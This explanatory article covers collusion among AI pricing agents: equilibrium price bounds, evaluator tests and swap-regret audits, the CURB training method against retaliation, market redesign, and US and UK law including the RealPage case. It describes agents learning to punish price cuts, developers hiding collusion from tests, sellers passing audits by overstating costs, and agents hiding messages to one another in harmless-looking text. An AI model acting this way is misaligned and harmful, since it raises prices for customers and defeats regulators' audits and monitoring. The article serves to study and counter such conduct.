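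Collina and colleagues prove that with N sellers, the average market price falls to at most the order of (1 + ln N)/N. They also construct an equilibrium that reaches this value, about 0.33 with ten sellers and 0.06 with a hundred. In that equilibrium, only one agent responds to the person's price cuts, and it picks its prices at random, much as the optimiser above does. With grim trigger, the price would instead fall to zero.

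The result holds only if the person replaces an agent that earned no more than the median profit. Collina and colleagues construct an exception in which one agent always charges slightly less than 1 and takes the whole market, while the others threaten one another into charging 1. A person who replaces the agent with the lower price will also learn to charge just under 1, so the price hardly changes, however many sellers there are.

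If several people use no-regret rules, the average price in a long game can be at most M/eᴹ⁻¹, where M is the number of people. This limit is 0.74 for two people, 0.41 for three, 0.20 for four and 0.09 for five. It no longer depends on whom the people replace or what strategies the agents use. Adding more agents cannot raise it, because the people compete with each other as well as with the agents.

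Real people may not price this way. A manager who keeps her price high because earlier cuts led to price wars has regret in every round, so the theorem does not cover her. The laboratory evidence is mixed. Collina and colleagues cite two experiments in which prices rose as more sellers used AI agents, and another in which markets that mixed people and agents had lower prices than markets of people alone.

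The agents may also adapt to the person. In the main results, they keep strategies that must leave anyone who abandons the equilibrium with a low profit, and this brings the price down. If the agents know which seller is human and form a new equilibrium around that person's rule, they no longer have to hold the person's profit down. Collina and colleagues prove that the price can then stay close to 1 even in a large market. Pricing at cost can also be an equilibrium among the agents, so the theorem does not show which equilibrium they would reach.

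## What can an evaluator establish without a list of equilibria?

An evaluator does not need to know which equilibrium the sellers will play if the worst equilibrium outcome is still acceptable for customers. Otherwise, she has to examine the agents or change the market they operate in.

### The best and worst outcomes for customers

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, each unit costs them 20, and customers buy 100 − p units at the lower of the two prices, p. Consider only equilibria in which both sellers charge the same constant price and share the sales equally. Consumer surplus, the most customers would have paid minus what they pay, is then (100 − p)²/2 per round. It is 3,200 at the competitive price of 20 and 800 at the monopoly price of 60.

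The harshest threat is to charge 20 for ever, which leaves both sellers without profit. At any price above 20 and up to 60, the sustainability inequality then holds if δ is at least 1/2, the threshold found earlier for two firms selling the same product. If the shared price is above 60, a seller does best by dropping to 60, where it earns the whole monopoly profit of 1,600. At a price of 80, each seller earns 600, so it has no reason to do this if 600 ≥ (1 − δ) × 1,600, which requires a δ of at least 0.625. In general, the highest sustainable price is 60 + 40√(2δ − 1), which gives these ranges:

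| δ | Sustainable prices | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 20 only | 3,200 |
| 0.5 | 20 to 60 | 800 to 3,200 |
| 0.625 | 20 to 80 | 200 to 3,200 |
| 0.9 | 20 to about 96 | 9 to 3,200 |
| 0.99 | 20 to about 99.6 | 0.1 to 3,200 |

At a δ of 0.5, the evaluator can certify that customers get a surplus of at least 800 in any equilibrium of this kind, whatever learning method or prompt the sellers use. At a δ of 0.625, she can certify a surplus of only 200, which is less than customers would get from a monopolist. A price of 80 hurts the sellers too, but neither can profitably drop to 60 alone, because doing so would start a price war.

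Surpluses of 800 and 3,200 are both equilibrium outcomes at a δ of 0.5, so the evaluator can't predict from the range alone which surplus customers will get. That would require evidence about how these particular agents learn or where they start.

The upper limit of 3,200 also holds if prices vary, because customers and sellers together never gain more than 3,200 in a round and no equilibrium leaves a seller with a loss on average. Before calling the lower limit a guarantee, the evaluator should check other price patterns, such as random prices. She also needs a reliable estimate of δ. She can guarantee a surplus of 500 only if δ is at most about 0.52, and sellers that reprice daily are usually far more patient than that.

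For most software sellers the worst case is therefore close to zero, but the calculation is still useful for comparing markets. Three sellers can sustain a constant price above 20 only if δ is at least 2/3. At a δ of 0.625, adding a third seller would raise the guaranteed surplus from 200 to 3,200, and a merger that reduced the number of sellers back to two would lower it to 200.

The guarantee applies only to agents in equilibrium. Two badly trained agents that charge 90 whatever happens leave customers a surplus of 50, even when δ is 0.5. An evaluator who wants to rule this out has to test the agents.

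### Forcing a deviation

The most direct test is to override one agent's action and watch how the others respond, as Calvano and colleagues did with their Q-learners. To separate the effect of the override from changes that would have happened anyway, the evaluator can run two copies of the market from the same starting point and intervene in only one.

An evaluator who tests how agents respond to a price cut has to track profits until prices recover, because a visible reaction may be too mild to deter the cut. Suppose both agents above have settled at 60 and δ is 0.9. The evaluator makes one of them charge 59 for a round, so it sells 41 units and earns 1,599 instead of 800, a gain of 799. If its rival then charges 20 for one round before both return to 60, the agent that cut its price loses 720 in present value, and the cut is still profitable. If the rival charges 20 for two rounds, the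 loss is 1,368 and the cut is unprofitable.

A rival that lowers its price after a deviation may be competing rather than punishing. If it expects the deviator to charge 59 again and prices are whole numbers, its most profitable reply is 58. Dropping to 20 would give up profit to hurt the deviator, so it is much stronger evidence of punishment. The absence of a reaction is also ambiguous, because two agents that always charge 60 would show no retaliation in a test even though customers kept paying the monopoly price.

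An evaluator also may not be able to test every situation. For two sellers with 15 prices and one round of recall, an evaluator can check all 3,150 single departures for each seller. With two rounds of recall there are 708,750, and for a language model that reads 20 periods of prices and its own notes, a complete check is impossible. Hartline and colleagues warn that simulated inputs may differ from those an algorithm meets in use, and that a developer could hide collusion from the tests, which they compare to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. A forced deviation can therefore show that an agent retaliates in a particular situation, but finding no retaliation is weak evidence about situations the evaluator did not try.

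The evaluator should run the test on copies of the agents where she can, because under grim trigger, one forced defection in a live system permanently ends cooperation. That might benefit a cartel's customers, but it would do harm where everyone wants the agents to cooperate.

### Auditing prices for regret

An evaluator without access to the agents can examine their records. Hartline and colleagues propose that the law require each seller to show that its swap regret is low. Any price that depends on a threat of punishment leaves the seller with swap regret, so the auditor doesn't need to identify the threat or see the rival's software.

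For each round, the seller logs the price it charged, the quantity it sold and the probability that its algorithm assigned to each possible price. The auditor estimates what the seller would have sold at other prices from the rounds in which it charged them, giving more weight to prices it rarely chose.

Suppose the rival always charges 60, and the seller charges 60 with probability 0.9 and 59 with probability 0.1. In 1,000 rounds, the seller charges 59 about 100 times and sells 41 units each time. The auditor weights each of these rounds by ten, because the seller charges 59 in only a tenth of rounds, and estimates that 59 would have sold 41 units in a typical round. Replacing 60 with 59 would have raised profit by 799 in the nine-tenths of rounds where the seller charged 60. The seller's regret is therefore about 719 per round, and the seller fails the audit.

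When demand varies, rare prices make the estimate unreliable. If the seller charges 59 once in 1,000 rounds, one round of unusually high demand at that price is counted as 1,000 such rounds. According to *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, the original estimate becomes accurate over T rounds if the probability of the rarest price stays well above T^(−1/4) as T grows. T^(−1/4) is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100 million, which would take more than 11,000 years of hourly repricing. These figures are only a guide because the condition concerns growth rates. The paper describes its own theoretical data requirement as large too, and recommends the audit mainly for online markets with very frequent transactions.

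The original audit also requires sellers to charge every price with some probability, even prices they have good reasons to avoid, but the refined version drops this requirement. For a price that the seller never tries, the auditor assumes the highest sales that fit the record. Since demand does not rise with price, this is at most what the seller sold at a lower price in the same conditions. This assumption prevents sellers from passing by refusing to test lower prices. However, some competitive sellers fail because their records are not enough to prove that they have no regret.

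Sellers could pass an audit by overstating their costs. If both charge 60 and their true cost is 20, they have large regret. If the cost were 59, however, 60 would be the best whole-number price, since it would earn 20 and any other price would earn nothing or lose money. An auditor who accepts any cost up to 59 must therefore pass them. If she knows that the cost is at most 30, they fail, because even at a cost of 30, a price of 59 earns 1,189 and 60 earns only 600. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* finds the same effect in simulations with Q-learners, whose estimated regret was high when the auditor knew their costs precisely and low when she allowed a wide range. An auditor may therefore need to investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry, or require software vendors to log the cost that each client enters.

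A seller can also pass by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less. The audit judges one run of an algorithm rather than the algorithm itself, so a seller whose software decides at random whether to collude passes if the result is competition. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* argues that no audit based only on observable data can do better.

Hartline and colleagues considered a more lenient measure, policy regret, which accounts for rivals' reactions. Under grim trigger, a seller that charges 60 has no policy regret if δ is high enough, because undercutting would have started a price war. They reject this standard for pricing because it would allow the collusion they want to prevent. Swap regret is too strict where cooperation is welcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who always cooperate each have a swap regret of 2 per round, so both would fail.

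### Training agents not to retaliate

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) presents CURB, a method that measures retaliation directly and aims to train agents out of it. CURB compares an agent's choices after a rival has defected with its choices after the rival has cooperated, using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all actions. If an agent always charges 60 after cooperation, but after a defection charges 60 half the time and 20 otherwise, the distance is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5. The distance is 0 if the agent ignores defections and 1 if it never takes the same action after a defection as after cooperation.

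They prove that, when a threat of punishment sustains cooperation between two agents, this distance must be at least

(1 − δ)Δ / (highest payoff − lowest payoff),

where Δ is the total discounted loss that the punishment inflicts and the payoffs are those possible in one round. The reasoning is that an agent can punish only by acting differently. If it shifts a tenth of its probability to other actions, it can change its rival's expected payoff by at most a tenth of the payoff range in each round.

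In the duopoly above, with prices between 20 and 100, one-round payoffs range from 0 to 1,600. Grim trigger reduces the deviator's average payoff from 800 to 0, so the distance must be at least about 0.5, and it is actually 1. This minimum is much lower for patient agents that punish mildly. Their punishment only has to cancel a gain of about 800, which implies a minimum distance of 0.05 at a δ of 0.9 and 0.005 at 0.99. Noise in the data could easily hide differences that small.

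In every round, CURB subtracts a penalty from an agent's reward: the measured distance times a number λ. The penalty alone would not stop two agents from charging the monopoly price unconditionally, since neither would be retaliating. So every 100 rounds, CURB also gives each agent five invented experiences in which the agent undercuts its rivals and none of them responds.

The researchers tested this in the duopoly of Calvano and colleagues, with 20 runs for each condition. They compared it with two rules under which a platform decides which seller to show to customers, and tested the agents from those conditions after removing the rule:

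| Training condition | Average prices of the two sellers | Profit-gain index |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.81, 1.82 | 0.88 |
| Platform uses current prices | 1.45, 1.72 | 0.07 |
| Platform also uses past prices | 1.52, 1.57 | 0.04 |
| CURB, λ = 0.2 | 1.47, 1.47 | 0.003 |

At this λ, CURB's penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and its invented experiences alone had little effect. With three sellers, λ had to be 0.5 to bring the index close to zero. CURB also worked in a market where firms choose quantities, and it substantially reduced collusion between neural-network learners. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, an ordinary Q-learner competing with it cut its price too, and then both prices recovered. An agent trained with only the penalty, at a λ of 0.5, did not respond to the cut.

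These results are more convincing than the accompanying theorem. Sivachandran and Paleja claim that, if λ is large enough, no equilibrium that relies on punishment can remain a resting point of Q-learning. But the penalty depends on the agent's whole policy, so at a resting point it lowers every Q-table entry by the same amount.

The earlier table for grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma shows why this matters. At a δ of 0.9, its entries for cooperating and defecting are 30 and 14 after joint cooperation, and 9 and 10 otherwise. A penalty of 20 per round, which is above the paper's threshold of about 14, lowers every entry by 200, to −170 and −186 after joint cooperation, and −191 and −190 otherwise. The agent therefore still prefers the same actions, and grim trigger remains a resting point. The proof assumes that Q-learners compare whole policies, when they only compare actions. The theorem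 would in any case require a λ of at least about 1 in the pricing experiments, where the largest value tested was 0.5.

The measure also depends on observing defections. CURB uses data from the last 500 rounds, and the agents explore less as training continues. On the usual exponential schedule, each agent makes about nine exploratory choices in a 500-round window after one million rounds, but after two million it explores at all in only about one window in six. Once prices have settled, an evaluator would have to force deviations to find out whether the agents still retaliate.

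When wholesale costs fall in a real market, two petrol stations may both cut their prices, one a day after the other. The second station's price then appears to depend on the first's, even if its software never looks at rivals. The main price experiments kept costs and demand fixed, so they do not show how often CURB would penalise such behaviour. All the sellers in them also used CURB in training, but a firm has little reason to adopt a method that lowers its profit unless its competitors must do the same.

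### Changing the market

A regulator or platform can also make collusion harder without knowing which equilibrium the agents would choose. The sustainability inequality implies that collusion is harder to sustain when an agent gains more immediately by deviating or loses less from later punishment.

Hiding rivals' actions weakens punishment, but hiding them only partly may achieve little. In the quantity market, Sivachandran and Paleja let agents see only a market price that moved with random demand. This reduced collusion but left it well above zero. Sugaya and Wolitzky's limits likewise leave room for almost complete cooperation between patient players when signals are right 90 per cent of the time. Sellers can usually see any price that customers can see, so a platform that effectively hides prices from sellers may also prevent customers from comparing them.

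Slower repricing gives an undercutter longer to profit before its rivals respond, but in the duopoly above it eliminates collusion only if it pushes δ below 1/2. At a yearly interest rate of 10 per cent, the sellers would have to keep each price for more than seven years for that to happen. If there is also a 1 per cent chance each day that their relationship ends, about ten weeks is enough. A rule that limits sellers to one price change per day would therefore not remove this kind of collusion, although it could reduce the advantage of a seller that reacts faster than its rivals. The rule might even make collusion easier where sellers observe only a noisy market price, since Sannikov and Skrzypacz's earlier result implies that very frequent moves can prevent collusion there.

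Platform rules can raise the reward for undercutting by sending more customers to cheaper sellers. Both rules in the table brought the index close to zero, even though the researchers removed the rules before testing. But the rule based only on current prices left one seller charging much more than the other. These rules also need a central platform whose operator wants low prices, and an operator that takes a percentage of each sale may not.

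All these measures can damage cooperation that people want. Suppose two delivery firms' agents take turns using a loading bay, and an agent that jumps the queue loses its next turn. If neither agent can see who jumped the queue, the threat disappears. If the developers penalise every response to a defection, an agent that keeps waiting will lose its turn repeatedly. The inequality is the same for a cartel and for a useful agreement, because it includes only the players' own payoffs.

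Sivachandran and Paleja point out that CURB's designer chooses which actions count as defections, and so can limit it to coordination that harms outsiders. This requires someone to identify the harm in advance. When agents set prices, consumer surplus is a reasonable measure of that harm, but the people affected may be harder to identify when agents negotiate contracts or share computing resources.

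### What the law covers

In the United States, high prices that result only from sellers anticipating one another's reactions are mostly legal. Hartline and colleagues cite the Supreme Court's 1993 *Brooke Group* decision, which describes tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". Recent decisions under the Sherman Act, the main federal law against cartels, require an agreement. Courts can infer one from circumstantial evidence, but similar prices alone are not enough. Judge Stephen Breyer raised a practical reason for this in a 1988 case, when he asked how a court could order a firm to set prices without considering how its competitors would react. Two agents that independently learn to punish price cuts may therefore break no federal law against price-fixing.

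The best-known American case concerns RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the government's allegations that RealPage and landlords unlawfully agreed to share confidential information and to use the software in ways that aligned their rents. The government also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software. It did not have to argue that independent algorithms had learned to collude.

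Under the settlement, RealPage generally may not use competitors' non-public data to recommend rents. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Landlords must remain free to reject recommendations, and a monitor will supervise RealPage for three years. RealPage did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing, as The MortgagePoint reported in *RealPage Agrees to Settle Antitrust Lawsuit With DOJ Over Rent Algorithm* (2025). A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026).

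These terms restrict the software's inputs more than its responses to rivals. RealPage may still use public data, so restricting inputs alone would not stop agents from watching advertised rents and retaliating against cuts, as the Q-learners did.

In October 2026, another federal court approved settlements worth $359.9 million between renters and 41 landlords and property managers, IBTimes UK reports in *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*. The plan for dividing the money uses estimated overcharges of 2 to 13 per cent, depending on the local market. The companies deny wrongdoing, the court has not ruled on the allegations, and the renters' claims against RealPage remain open.

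Some states and cities have gone further than federal law. The MortgagePoint reports that the governors of California and New York signed laws against rent-setting software in October 2025, and that Philadelphia, Seattle and other cities have passed ordinances against it. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that North Carolina's own case was still active when the judge approved the federal settlement.

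The United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has begun to address agents explicitly, publishing research and guidance on *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) in March. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the research, although mainly about consumer protection, also raises the risk that agents' behaviour could lead to collusive outcomes. The CMA discussed that risk in more detail the same month in *AI and collusion* (2026). It warned that agents could learn to coordinate without being told to, or hide messages to one another in harmless-looking text. It advised firms that use language models for pricing to test how different prompts affect the models and to include explicit instructions against collusion.

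The main British prohibition on collusion also requires an agreement or a "concerted practice", a looser form of coordination between firms. The prohibition covers firms that exchange confidential information through a shared pricing tool. In March 2026, the CMA opened an investigation into whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott had exchanged such information through a tool run by the data company CoStar, as TLT reports in *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*.

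If algorithms coordinate without such an exchange, the CMA can instead open a market investigation, which examines how a whole market works. It may then be able to impose remedies for the coordination without establishing that the firms reached any understanding, tacit or explicit.
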